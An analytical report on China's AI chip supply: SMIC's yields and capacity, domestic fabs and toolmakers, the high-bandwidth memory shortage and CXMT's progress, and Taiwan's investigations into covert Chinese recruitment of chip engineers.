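Doubling the defect density halves the output of the larger die but cuts the smaller one's by only a third. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950, which relies much more on SMIC than the 910C did. Each 950 has less room for arithmetic units, but each wafer yields more working silicon. At 0.2 defects per cm², the working 400 mm² dies from a wafer have about 80 percent more total area than the working 665 mm² dies would.

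The formula counts only defect-free dies. Huawei can also use some defective dies in slower versions of a chip, so the number of usable dies is higher.

### Estimates of SMIC's yield and capacity

Outsiders disagree about SMIC's yield. In 2023, Patel and colleagues called the yield of N+2 good. Their sources in China put its defect density at about 0.14 per cm², roughly twice that of TSMC's N5 and N6. They acknowledged that this was hearsay but noted that the transistors looked clean in teardown images and performance varied little from phone to phone. In 2025, Patel and colleagues called the yields of SMIC's 7 nm-class processes poor, partly because Ascend dies are so large.

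The difference in die size may explain much of the change. At 0.14 defects per cm², the yield would be 82 percent for a phone chip the size of the Kirin 9030, about 140 mm², and 39 percent for a 910C die. A factory can therefore lose most of its large AI dies even when most of its phone chips work.

*Innovation under Pressure* gives two figures for Ascend yield that are hard to reconcile. One is TP Huang's 30 good dies per wafer, and the other is a reported single-digit number out of about 60. For a 665 mm² die, 30 out of 60 implies 0.10 defects per cm², and nine out of 60 implies 0.29. Neither figure comes from factory records, so the true yield could be anywhere in this range or outside it.

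This uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether processors limit Huawei's output. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that Ascend would need at most 20,000 of SMIC's wafers a month. That would be enough for about 2.5 million 910Cs a year with 21 good dies per wafer, but fewer than a million with eight. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips of all types in 2026 falls between these figures. Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI both think high-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit.

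Estimates of SMIC's total capacity at 7 nm and below are closer together. Patel and colleagues gave a conservative forecast of 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. *Innovation under Pressure* estimates that SMIC has bought enough ASML scanners for about 70,000 wafers a month, split equally between two factories in Shanghai, SN1 and SN2. It adds that factories linked to Huawei and the foundry Hua Hong could bring China's total close to 100,000 by the end of 2026.

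Phone chips and server processors use part of this capacity. *Innovation under Pressure* also reports that the central authorities pressed SMIC into reserving most of its advanced capacity for Huawei. Other designers share what is left. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) presents this shortage as a more immediate constraint than design ability. Cambricon, for example, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but SMIC would have to take wafers from other customers to supply them (Tom's Hardware, *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*). Huawei may therefore have enough wafers while its Chinese competitors do not.

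SMIC's results confirm that demand is strong. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC is raising its prices, and that in the second quarter of 2026 its revenue exceeded $3 billion for the first time and it used 93.7 percent of its capacity. Revenue rose again in the third quarter, to $3.19 billion, with 90.8 percent from China. These figures cover everything SMIC makes. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) reports that its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed the third-quarter growth to AI-related products such as controllers, specialty memory and BCD chips, a type often used for power management. The growth is therefore weak evidence that SMIC is making many more AI processors.

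### The new factories

Very few of the dozens of factories that the New York Times described can make an AI processor. In August 2026, James called SMIC China's only 7 nm-class foundry. Many Chinese factories make older types of chips for cars, appliances and industrial equipment. China has about 30 percent of the world market for these chips, according to a Rhodium Group estimate cited by DW.

The table lists the factories and companies most relevant to advanced processors, based on *Innovation under Pressure* and Ahmad and Wagner.

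| Factory or company | Location | Products | Link to Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC's SN1 and SN2 | Shanghai | Processors at 7 nm and below | Huawei is the main customer |
| Pengxinwei (PXW) | Shenzhen | 14 nm first, then 7 nm | Employs former Huawei engineers and tests tools for Huawei's network |
| Dongguan factory | Dongguan | Advanced processors, still in development | Part of Huawei's manufacturing complex |
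| Hua Hong and its affiliate HLMC | Shanghai | Mostly older chips; licensing N+2 and N+3 from SMIC | Could make Huawei's designs |
| SwaySure | Shenzhen | Logic chips at 14 to 28 nm; possible memory supplier | Media reports place it in Huawei's network |

It is unclear how far Huawei controls the factories linked to it. The Shenzhen government has funded PXW, but Patel and colleagues believe Huawei itself owns and runs a network of factories staffed by its own employees. They estimate that Huawei spent almost nothing on chipmaking equipment in 2022 but $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

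In 2025 Patel and colleagues cited reports that these factories could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. *Innovation under Pressure* was more cautious, predicting that they would struggle to reach commercial yields even at 14 nm before moving to 7 nm. It expected PXW to have limited 7 nm capacity by late 2026 and to start with the Ascend 950. The cautious forecast looks more accurate so far, since SMIC was still China's only 7 nm-class foundry in August. A company can buy machines in a year or two, but finding and fixing the causes of defects takes longer. Huawei's network has been recruiting engineers from other Chinese chip companies, which has caused resentment in the industry.

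Hua Hong may be able to move faster because it doesn't have to develop its own process. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong and HLMC because the government told it to. Hua Hong still has to get the same results on its own machines. If it succeeds, sanctions on SMIC alone will have less effect.

### Chinese toolmakers

Multi-patterning relies heavily on etching and deposition machines, and Chinese toolmakers are much stronger in these than in lithography. AMEC had installed more than 5,000 etching chambers by the end of 2024. Naura reports 3,000 and has the widest range of products. Both companies replaced American suppliers at SMIC and at Chinese memory factories, so they could test and improve their machines in daily production.

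SiCarrier, a younger company backed by the Shenzhen government, is closely tied to Huawei. NPR's *In the shadow of U.S. export controls* reports that its products include machines for epitaxy, which grows crystal layers on a wafer, and atomic layer deposition, which adds extremely thin films. Patel and colleagues say it has raised $2.8 billion. SiCarrier claims to have tools in most of China's advanced factories, but *Innovation under Pressure* considers its size, revenue and customer list unverified. Before an exhibition in October 2025, rumours spread that the company would present a breakthrough, possibly in EUV, but it showed software for designing circuit boards.

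The state-backed company SMEE planned to finish a lithography scanner for 28 nm chips in 2022, but the first one reached SMIC only in the summer of 2025. SMIC is also testing a scanner from Yuliangsheng, which SiCarrier half owns. That scanner uses water between the lens and the wafer, like ASML's best DUV machines, and is probably meant for 28 nm chips. SMIC doesn't yet need Chinese scanners for the most demanding layers of its 7 nm chips, because it has enough ASML scanners.

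The Chinese government wants chipmakers to buy more domestic equipment. In late 2025 officials began telling them informally that at least half the tools for new capacity should be Chinese, according to *Innovation under Pressure*. Officials usually reject proposals below that level but allow exceptions for advanced production, where suitable Chinese machines may not exist.

Foreign controls on chipmaking equipment still have gaps. ASML has been unable to sell its most precise DUV scanners to China since 2023. But Patel and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that Chinese companies, even some SMIC factories, could still buy the older NXT:1980 series, which is good enough to make 7 nm chips. They added that Japan and the Netherlands often follow new American rules months later, if at all, which gives Chinese companies time to stockpile machines.

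In February 2026 the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay more than $252 million for 56 illegal re-exports to SMIC of equipment worth about $126 million. This was the maximum fine, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). The fine may deter other suppliers, but it does not remove the equipment from SMIC.

### Who makes Alibaba's chips

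There is little public evidence about which foundry makes T-Head's Zhenwu chips. Ahmad and Wagner mention T-Head only as a company that could benefit if SMIC's processes spread to other factories, which does not show that T-Head has placed an order.

The US rules make a Chinese foundry the most likely choice for the new V900. Even before November 2026, a foreign foundry could make a chip with high-bandwidth memory for T-Head without a licence only if the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The performance T-Head claims for the V900 would be hard to achieve within that limit. SMIC is the obvious candidate, with Hua Hong as a possible later alternative. It is harder to tell who made the older Zhenwu chips, because a foreign foundry could have made some of them before the 2025 rule.

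SMIC probably had enough capacity to make the 560,000 Zhenwu chips shipped by April 2026. If each chip were as large as the 910C and SMIC got only ten from each wafer, they would have taken 56,000 wafers, or about a month of its estimated advanced capacity in 2026.

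## The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

China has had even more trouble making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than making processors. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked HBM. Later estimates raised the number of finished chips to about 800,000 because Huawei had a large stock of South Korean memory. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026.

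### How memory limits speed

To generate a token for a single user, a chip has to read every parameter that the model uses for that token. This sets an upper limit on speed:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

If a model has 70 billion one-byte parameters and uses all of them for every token, the chip reads 70 GB per token.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth | Maximum tokens per second for one user |
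|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 1.6 TB/s | 23 |
| Ascend 910C | 3.2 TB/s | 46 |
| Ascend 950DT | 4 TB/s | 57 |
| Nvidia B300 | 8 TB/s | 114 |

Each token takes about 140 billion operations, which a 910C can do in 0.09 milliseconds at its peak INT8 speed. Reading the parameters takes 22 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time, and making them faster would not help.

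Storing the parameters at 4 bits doubles the limit. This works even on chips that can't calculate at 4 bits, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank Institute for Progress. Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-R1 also require less data to be read from memory, but the system still needs enough memory to store all their parameters.

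A chip can serve several users each time it reads the parameters, but it needs extra memory to cache each conversation. After loading the 70 GB model, a 910C has 58 GB left, enough for 11 conversations of a hypothetical 5 GB each. It then reads 125 GB to generate one more token for every user, which takes 39 milliseconds. Total output rises from 46 to about 280 tokens per second, while each user's speed falls to 26 tokens per second. With more memory, the chip could serve more users at once.

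### How manufacturers build a stack

According to ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, the three main elements of HBM are the memory dies, a base die that routes signals in and out, and the packaging that holds the stack together. The memory dies are a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. Tom's Hardware reports that HBM3 dies are three to four times as large as ordinary DRAM dies, so each wafer holds far fewer of them.

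The factory etches deep, narrow holes into the wafer and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias carry signals and power between the layers of the finished stack. The factory then glues the wafer to a carrier for support and grinds the wafer down to about 50 micrometres. It cuts the wafer into dies and stacks them, usually eight or twelve high, on a base die. Tiny solder bumps normally connect the layers. The packaging plant then places the stack and the processor side by side on an interposer, a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring.

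Manufacturers test the dies before stacking and the whole stack afterwards, because thinning and bonding can cause new damage. Spare memory cells and connections can make up for small faults. But replacing a bad layer in the middle of a bonded stack is impractical, so a serious fault in one layer wastes all the others.

If each layer has a probability p of surviving, a stack of n layers works with probability pⁿ. At 97 percent per layer, 78 percent of eight-layer stacks and 69 percent of twelve-layer stacks work. At 90 percent, the figures fall to 43 and 28 percent.

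Packaging causes further losses. Epoch AI assumes that 20 percent of Huawei's packages fail, and each failed 910C can waste eight memory stacks and two processor dies.

China can still import many of the machines for this work. According to Epoch AI, US export controls cover tools for filling the vias with copper, but not most bonding equipment. They also cover via-etching machines from the American company Lam Research, but not from Japan's Tokyo Electron.

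### The US control and the stockpile

Three companies supply nearly all the world's HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, their rounded shares of revenue were 50 percent for SK Hynix, 33 percent for Samsung and 18 percent for the American company Micron, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Memory is also the largest part of an AI chip's cost. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending across the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025.

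In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of advanced HBM to China, including memory made in South Korea. McGuire points out that HBM3E, the type used in Nvidia's H200, falls under the ban only when a company exports it separately. A Chinese buyer with permission to import H200s can therefore get HBM3E as part of the chip, but Huawei can't buy the same memory for an Ascend.

Chinese companies stocked up on high-bandwidth memory before the control took effect. Epoch AI puts the stockpile at about 13 million stacks of 16 GB each. Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* cites a SemiAnalysis figure of 11.4 million stacks from Samsung. Both figures may be right if SK Hynix supplied most of the difference.

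By October 2025, every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found HBM from Samsung or SK Hynix, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). Those teardowns came before the Ascend 950, so they don't show where that chip's memory comes from.

Epoch AI's estimate of how many memory stacks Huawei had left at the start of 2026 depends on how much of the stockpile it received. At an assumed 80 percent, Huawei had 10.4 million stacks. It used 7.6 million of them, including those lost in failed packages, to make about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. That left 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. At 90 percent, the remainder would have been enough for 410,000.

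Smuggling provides some additional HBM. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that smugglers bring HBM into China through Hong Kong and with decoy processors, presumably to pass it off as part of a finished chip. Huawei has told some clients to find their own HBM, and a Shenzhen broker put the price at about $4,000. If that buys one 24 GB stack, the price is about $167 per gigabyte.

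Epoch AI estimated how much memory was smuggled from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, assuming they charged $15 per gigabyte. If the distributors charged much more, they sold much less memory and the estimate is too high, though they may have charged far less than the broker's price. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative.

### CXMT's slow start in HBM

CXMT is already a large maker of ordinary memory, and its 10 percent share of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 made it the fourth-largest supplier. Citrini Research forecasts that CXMT will be able to process about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, only 25,000 fewer than Micron, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*. CXMT's rise has led to criminal cases in South Korea over memory technology.

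HBM has been harder to produce. CXMT originally aimed to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026, but it had not yet placed orders for mass production around the time of that year's Semicon China trade fair, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* later reported that the company had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the next generation.

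On 28 October, two anonymous sources told Reuters that CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers. One of them said CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. The quantities in the earlier report may therefore have been samples. In tests, the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. Samsung, by comparison, was already selling HBM4 and had shipped samples of HBM4E.

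The sources put CXMT's yield at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. For twelve-layer stacks, a success rate per layer of 87 to 90 percent at CXMT and 97 percent at SK Hynix would be enough to explain the difference. At a yield of 25 percent, CXMT gets a little over a third as many good stacks as SK Hynix from the same number of dies. CXMT is going ahead with HBM3E because Chinese chip designers can't get enough memory elsewhere, even though its version will probably cost more than foreign equivalents.

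CXMT also uses only a small part of its capacity for HBM. SemiAnalysis, whose forecasts Epoch AI cites, estimates that CXMT allocated 5,000 wafers a month to HBM in late 2025. It expects 30,000 by late 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 by late 2028. The late-2026 figure is less than 9 percent of the company's total capacity. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished AI chip, which means that much of the capacity added in late 2026 won't produce chips until 2027.

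Other Chinese companies may help ease the shortage. The government is pushing CXMT to share its DRAM technology with SwaySure, JHICC and XMC, according to Tom's Hardware. XMC belongs to YMTC, China's main maker of flash storage, and has its own HBM project.

Huawei will not get all of this memory, because Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others need it too. A cluster of 500,000 Alibaba V900s, with 216 GB per chip, would need 108 million GB, about twice IFP's estimate of China's total HBM production in 2026.

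### What is inside Huawei's own memory

The Ascend 950 chips use memory that Huawei designed, but the company has revealed little about its production, as The Straits Times notes. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* suggests that the manufacturer could be CXMT, or Huawei itself with partners.

The 950PR's memory is probably not true HBM. A purported photograph shows the memory modules too far from the processor dies for HBM, according to Epoch AI, and the bandwidth is half that of the older 910C. Epoch AI thinks the chip uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory common in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. The lower bandwidth matters less in a chip designed for prefill.

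The 950DT has four memory stacks and comes with 96 or 144 GB. For the chip to reach 4 TB/s, each stack has to supply 1 TB/s, more than the roughly 0.8 TB/s of standard HBM3. CXMT would find that speed hard to reach if its HBM3E performs as Reuters' source described.

Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 shows how much Huawei depends on other kinds of memory:

| Chips | Likely source of memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
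| 950PR | Chinese memory other than HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16 percent of the 1.5 million chips would use Chinese HBM. DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 of the 950DT chips, which would be half of the year's supply. That helps explain why Huawei could raise the chip's price by 60 percent.

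Huawei is also working on a more ambitious design, with twice the data-pin density of the HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins*, reports that Huawei will present it at a chip conference in San Francisco in February 2027. The design has 4,096 data connections to HBM4's 2,048, so it could match HBM4's bandwidth with each connection running at half the speed.

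Its five layers are joined by hybrid bonding, which connects copper directly to copper instead of using solder bumps. YMTC already uses this technique for flash storage. But Huawei's version bonds whole wafers together before cutting them, so the factory can't remove bad dies first. If 90 percent of the dies on each wafer were good, at most 59 percent of the stacks would be good. Huawei would still need a factory that can make the design described in the upcoming conference paper in volume.

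### The estimate of 70 times

Tobin's New York Times article includes an estimate by Tim Fist, a director at the Institute for Progress, that companies outside China will make 70 times as much "memory storage capacity" as Chinese companies in 2026. The figure can't refer to all memory, because CXMT alone earns 10 percent of DRAM revenue, which means companies outside China earn at most nine times as much from DRAM as Chinese companies do.

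The same number appears in IFP's October 2025 report, where it refers only to HBM. The report takes a TrendForce forecast of 30 billion gigabits for worldwide shipments in 2026 and a SemiAnalysis forecast of 2.2 million stacks for CXMT. At 24 GB each, those stacks hold 0.42 billion gigabits. The ratio is therefore

(30 − 0.42) / 0.42 ≈ 70

IFP describes this as an American advantage, but the calculation includes all HBM made outside China, most of it by South Korean companies. Tobin's wording is more accurate on this point.

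AI Frontiers gives a higher estimate of Chinese production. Its best guess for 2026 is 7 million "dies", enough for about 600,000 AI chips with eight stacks each. The figure must refer to stacks, because 7 million individual dies would make fewer than 900,000 eight-layer stacks, enough for only about 110,000 chips. If each of the 7 million stacks holds 24 GB, the ratio falls to about 21.

Epoch AI later estimated that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers. This ratio compares two companies, unlike IFP's similar figure. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia takes 52 percent of the world's HBM and Huawei takes about 77 percent of China's. Scaling these amounts up to total world and Chinese supply gives a ratio of about 108 (73 × 0.77 / 0.52). The comparison with IFP is still inexact, because Epoch AI also allows for packaging losses and the delay before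 wafers become finished chips.

Events in 2026 fit the higher ratios better. CXMT's HBM3 fell behind schedule, and in late October it was still preparing for limited production of HBM3E at a low yield. CXMT probably won't reach the 2.2 million stacks that IFP assumed. If it doesn't, the HBM gap is more than 70-fold.

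## Hiring engineers from Taiwan

Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, so many of the engineers who know how to design and manufacture them live there. Some move to China for a job. Others stay in Taiwan and work for an office that hides its Chinese owner, sometimes from its own staff.

Taiwan's investigations mostly concern offices on the island, so they reveal more about chip designers than about the production engineers in the New York Times report. A chip designer can send files from anywhere, while a production engineer usually has to be near the machines.

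### Jobs in mainland China

A recruiter who wants to hire an existing team may start with its leader. New Taipei prosecutors described such a case in July 2022, involving two companies that make metal casings for Apple products. They said China's Luxshare approached the head of a research team that Taiwan's Catcher had stationed in mainland China and offered a large settling-in payment, a high salary and a management title once mass production began. Luxshare then recruited the team layer by layer. The prosecutors charged 14 people, alleging that more than ten employees divided up the work of copying Catcher's files before resigning, and that Luxshare used the files and the team to build a factory quickly.

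TSMC also has plants in China, including an older one in Shanghai and one in Nanjing that has made 16 nm chips since 2018. *Star Hostage* (2025) reports that engineers and support staff appear to move in significant numbers between these plants and Chinese-owned factories, some of which serve companies under sanctions. Chinese-owned factories can hire these people without recruiting in Taiwan.

Taiwan's Investigation Bureau, the justice ministry's counterpart to the FBI, says some Chinese companies also recruit through staffing agencies to conceal who is hiring, according to The Next Web's *Taiwan is investigating 17 Chinese firms for poaching its chip talent*. The employer may still control important appointments. Tsai and Chung report in *Four convicted over tech-talent poaching for China* that the Hsinchu District Court convicted four Taiwanese of illegal recruitment and found that some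 senior people were hired only after offices in China approved them. The four had to pay NT$450,000 (about $14,000) to the state.

### Offices that hide their Chinese owners

Rest of World's *Taiwan’s six-year hunt for China’s undercover chip labs* (2026) is the most detailed account of these offices. *166 Investigations, 36 Convictions* (Edwards, 2026) summarises its findings, including the story of a chip designer in Hsinchu, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry.

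In 2020 the designer joined Blue Ocean Smart System, which he understood to be an American company, to work on an AI chip. He later noticed that he had never spoken to an American colleague. The people in his weekly meetings, who received his code and designs, were all in Nanjing. Investigators raided the office in August 2021 and alleged that it was a front for a Nanjing company whose Chinese name differed from Blue Ocean's by one character. By the time the office closed, the designer had worked for the company for more than a year without leaving Taiwan.

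The Chinese company usually registers such an office as a foreign or local business, often with a non-Chinese person's name on the documents. Gongjin Electronics, which makes networking equipment, first applied openly. Prosecutors said that Taiwan rejected the application over alleged ties to the Chinese military, and that the company returned through a foreign investment structure with a Japanese national as its representative. The operating money still came from China.

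The Investigation Bureau has accused SMIC of a similar arrangement. Reuters' *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers* reported in March 2025 that, according to the bureau, SMIC had set up a subsidiary near Hsinchu that posed as a Samoan company and tried to hire engineers. Investigators also looked at Yunhe Zhiwang, or Cloudnix, which designs networking chips for data centres, in the same sweep. According to TrendForce, it operated through a Singaporean company and hired former Intel and Microsoft employees.

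Some of the alleged operations were fairly large. Prosecutors said that in 2019 a Xiaomi co-founder directed two former executives to start a phone chip business in Taiwan, and that the business recruited more than two dozen engineers. A court convicted both executives in 2024. In another case, prosecutors said that an unauthorised software office for the phone maker OnePlus had operated since 2014 and recruited more than 70 engineers. In November 2025 a court document revealed an arrest warrant for OnePlus's founder, Pete Lau. Prosecutors also charged two Taiwanese citizens with running the office for him.

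A Taiwanese company can give its Chinese partner access to a foundry as well as to engineers. SecDev's *Export Controls Evasion* describes how Bitmain, a Chinese company known for bitcoin-mining chips, set up IC Link in Taiwan to recruit engineers. MediaTek warned about its aggressive methods. Another Taiwanese company, WiseCore Tech, had a relationship with a Chinese company and placed orders with TSMC. SecDev says these arrangements helped Bitmain and its affiliates, particularly Sophgo, keep access to advanced chip technology. TSMC-made dies designed by Sophgo later turned up in Huawei's Ascend chips.

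### Pay, motives and numbers

News reports often say that Chinese companies offer Taiwanese engineers five to ten times their current pay. In Edwards' summary, this range comes from John Chen, a board director at the chip design company MicroIP who has worked in the industry for almost four decades. Chen said offers were often five times a Taiwanese salary, and that he had heard of later offers reaching ten times. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan cracks down on tech businesses with illegal Chinese ownership* presents the range as a general fact, although the tenfold figure is hearsay.

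The Blue Ocean designer earned $120,000 a year, roughly double the industry average. That implies an average of about $60,000, and five to ten times that average would be $300,000 to $600,000. A company might pay that to someone who can lead a production line or a large design team. It is less likely to be the normal rate for a 32-year-old designer, especially one who doesn't have to move.

The designer stayed both because the salary covered private school for his two children and because he liked the work. Vincent Huang, a lawyer who has represented more than a dozen people called in for questioning, said some of them struggled to prove that they could not have checked who was funding their employer. People who could not have checked can't be said to have chosen a Chinese company over a Taiwanese one.

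Others knew the risk and thought it worth taking. A man named Hsu told Resilience Media that before 2022 the penalties were light enough that an engineer might accept a possible two years in prison for $1 million. Ordinary pay in China has been improving too. *严查芯片人才流失！中国台湾地区突袭17家陆企* (凤凰网, 2026) cites an unnamed salary survey in which average pay for research staff at mainland chip equipment makers rose by more than 15 percent in 2025, while pay growth for similar jobs in Taiwan was weak. It adds that mainland companies are more flexible with shares and project bonuses.

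Estimates of how many engineers have gone to China are old. In 2019 the Taiwanese magazine Business Weekly estimated that more than 3,000 had left for mainland chip companies. That figure counts everyone who had left, so it doesn't show how many were still in China or had worked on advanced chips. In August 2020 Nikkei Asia reported that two Chinese projects had hired more than 100 engineers and managers from TSMC since the previous year. This figure is more specific but covers only two employers, one of which, HSMC in Wuhan, soon collapsed.

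Prosecutors said the Chinese chip designer ARK Semi had poached 50 research engineers since 2020, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Hui He, who leads chip research in China for the consultancy Omdia, thinks poaching has slowed in the past three to five years. She attributes this partly to tighter rules in Taiwan and the United States and partly to the growing supply of engineers in China.

### What Taiwanese law forbids

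The main law is the Act Governing Relations Between the People of the Taiwan Area and the Mainland Area, usually called the Cross-Strait Act. It requires a Chinese company to get a permit before doing any business in Taiwan. Taiwan prohibits Chinese investment in chip design and reviews it case by case in other parts of the chip industry, such as packaging, as Reuters' *Taiwan investigates 17 Chinese firms for suspected poaching of high tech talent* (2026) explains. A Chinese chip designer that wants an office in Hsinchu therefore has a strong reason to hide its ownership.

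In 2019 Taiwan raised the maximum fine for unauthorised mainland Chinese investment from NT$600,000 to NT$25 million (about $800,000). In 2022 it expressly banned Chinese companies from using non-Chinese shareholders or nominees to set up offices without permission. Winston & Strawn's *Taiwan's MOJ Raids 10 Chinese Tech Companies for Local Talent Poaching* notes that a company's representatives can be personally liable.

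Punishments in the convictions that Rest of World examined included prison terms of up to three years and fines from NT$120,000 to almost NT$25 million, according to 自由時報's *台灣歷時6年追查中國秘密晶片實驗室 外媒驚曝揪出166起非法滲透公司* (2026).

In one case, the Hsinchu District Court (臺灣新竹地方法院) imposed punishments at the lower end of the range of penalties. The defendants confessed to running an illegal business, and the court fined the company NT$500,000, or about $16,000. It sentenced the company's representative to six months in prison, with the option of paying NT$1,000 a day instead, or about NT$180,000 in total. A second person received a suspended five-month sentence. The company's fine equals about seven weeks of the Blue Ocean designer's pay. Losing the office and its staff would probably hurt a large Chinese company more than a fine of this size.

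The National Security Act carries much harsher penalties. Since 2022 it has punished the theft or unauthorised transfer of "national core key technologies" with up to 12 years in prison and a fine of up to NT$100 million (about $3.1 million). The government decides which technologies qualify. *Investing In... 2026* (Mao, Yu and Tien, 2026) reports that the first list, from December 2023, had 22 items in fields including defence, space, agriculture, semiconductors and information security. One of the semiconductor items is manufacturing at 14 nm and below, which includes the processes used for current AI chips.

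Some people also need permission to travel to mainland China. Winston & Strawn say the rule covers current and former staff of core technology industries or government-funded businesses for three years. Mao and colleagues say it covers only people who have taken part in government-funded research on the listed technologies within the past three years. On this narrower reading, a TSMC engineer who has worked only on projects the company paid for could go to Shanghai for a job interview without asking the government.

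### The raids

In 2020 the Investigation Bureau began a special operation against hidden Chinese investment in the technology sector and assigned all 2,000 of its investigators to it. By September 2026 it had completed 166 investigations into companies suspected of concealing ties to China, and others were still in progress. It had also closed 67 trade-secret investigations linked to China.

Rest of World found court records for 36 of the 166 cases. All 36 ended in convictions for operating without approval, and 33 involved companies that did research and development or chip design. The true number of convictions may be higher, because cases appear in the public database only after a judgment. The Hsinchu prosecutors' office alone has charged nearly 190 people in about 60 cases.

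The charge is usually operating without a permit because that is easy to check. A trade secrets case is much harder to prove because prosecutors have to show what information a person took, that it was secret and that the company had protected it. The Hsinchu office prosecutes about 70 percent of its cases of illegal Chinese business but only about 20 percent of its trade secret cases. A conviction under the Cross-Strait Act is therefore good evidence that a Chinese company ran a hidden office but no evidence that the office stole technology.

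The bureau often raids several companies at once and announces the results together. The table gives the size of six such sweeps. The figures come from Taiwan News for 2022, Silicon UK's *China Accused Of Poaching Talent Amidst Chip Plant Drive* for 2024, heise online's *Taiwan* for March 2025, Space Daily and the Taipei Times' *Chinese tech firms probed for illegal operation in Taiwan* (2025) for August 2025, and Reuters for 2026.

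| Sweep | Companies | Places searched | People questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23–26 May 2022 | 10 | Not reported | Nearly 70 |
| September 2024 | 8 | 30 | 65 |
| 18–27 March 2025 | 11 | 34 | 90 |
| 15 July–6 August 2025 | 16 | 70 | 120 |
| 16–26 March 2026 | 11 | 49 | 90 |
| 13 July–4 August 2026 | 17 | 64 | 114 |

The sweeps of March 2025 and March 2026 were separate operations, though each involved 11 companies and 90 people. Lee reports for Reuters that more than 185 agents took part in the March 2026 sweep. The summer 2026 sweep involved 330 agents.

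### Which companies the bureau named

News reports don't name Huawei, Alibaba or ByteDance among the companies in these sweeps. This is only weak evidence that they don't recruit in Taiwan, since the reports usually name just a few of the companies. The raids also target unapproved offices, and a company can recruit without one by flying engineers to Shenzhen for interviews.

The next table lists, by main business, 12 companies that the bureau named in 2025 and 2026. It also draws on StratNews Global's *Taiwan Probes Chinese Firms for Tech Talent Poaching* for the 2025 companies and 大纪元's *台湾调查17家中企非法挖角高科技人才* (2026) for the 2026 ones.

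| Business | Companies |
|---|---|
| Chip manufacturing and equipment | SMIC (foundry), ACM Research Shanghai (chipmaking machines) |
| Chip design | Cloudnix (networking), Novosense (analogue chips), Goke (video and storage), Actions Technology (audio), Torey (displays) |
| Other technology | Goertek (audio parts), Victory Giant (circuit boards), VNET (data centres), CosMX (batteries), Aosheng (carbon fibre) |

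Of the 12 companies, five are mainly outside the chip business and another five design chips, but none of those designers is known for data-centre AI accelerators. Some of the 12 matter to AI in other ways; for example, Victory Giant supplies circuit boards to Nvidia, and SMIC manufactures Huawei's processors. The toolmaker Naura, which the bureau named in 2024, supplies SMIC.

The total of 17 companies is a poor measure of China's recruitment for AI processors because it also covers carbon fibre and batteries, which have little to do with AI chips. The bureau does give AI as a reason for the raids, and it warned in its August 2026 statement that Taiwan could lose its advantage in AI research and development.

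Taiwan's Control Yuan, a government watchdog, examined the rules on exports and investment after Bloomberg reported in October 2023 that Taiwanese companies were helping Huawei build chip factories in China. The inquiry concerned four companies. Engineers whom a supplier sends to install equipment can pass on valuable experience, but they still work for the supplier and have not been hired by Huawei.

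### Replies from companies and Beijing

Most of the companies have not commented. None of those named in August 2026 immediately answered Reuters, and neither Xiaomi nor Lau has publicly responded to the allegations. The authorities raided the Taiwanese subsidiary of VeriSilicon, a Chinese chip design company, in 2022, but VeriSilicon's chief executive, Wayne Dai, told Chinese media that the subsidiary had only ever been a sales office, without engineers or equipment for testing chips.

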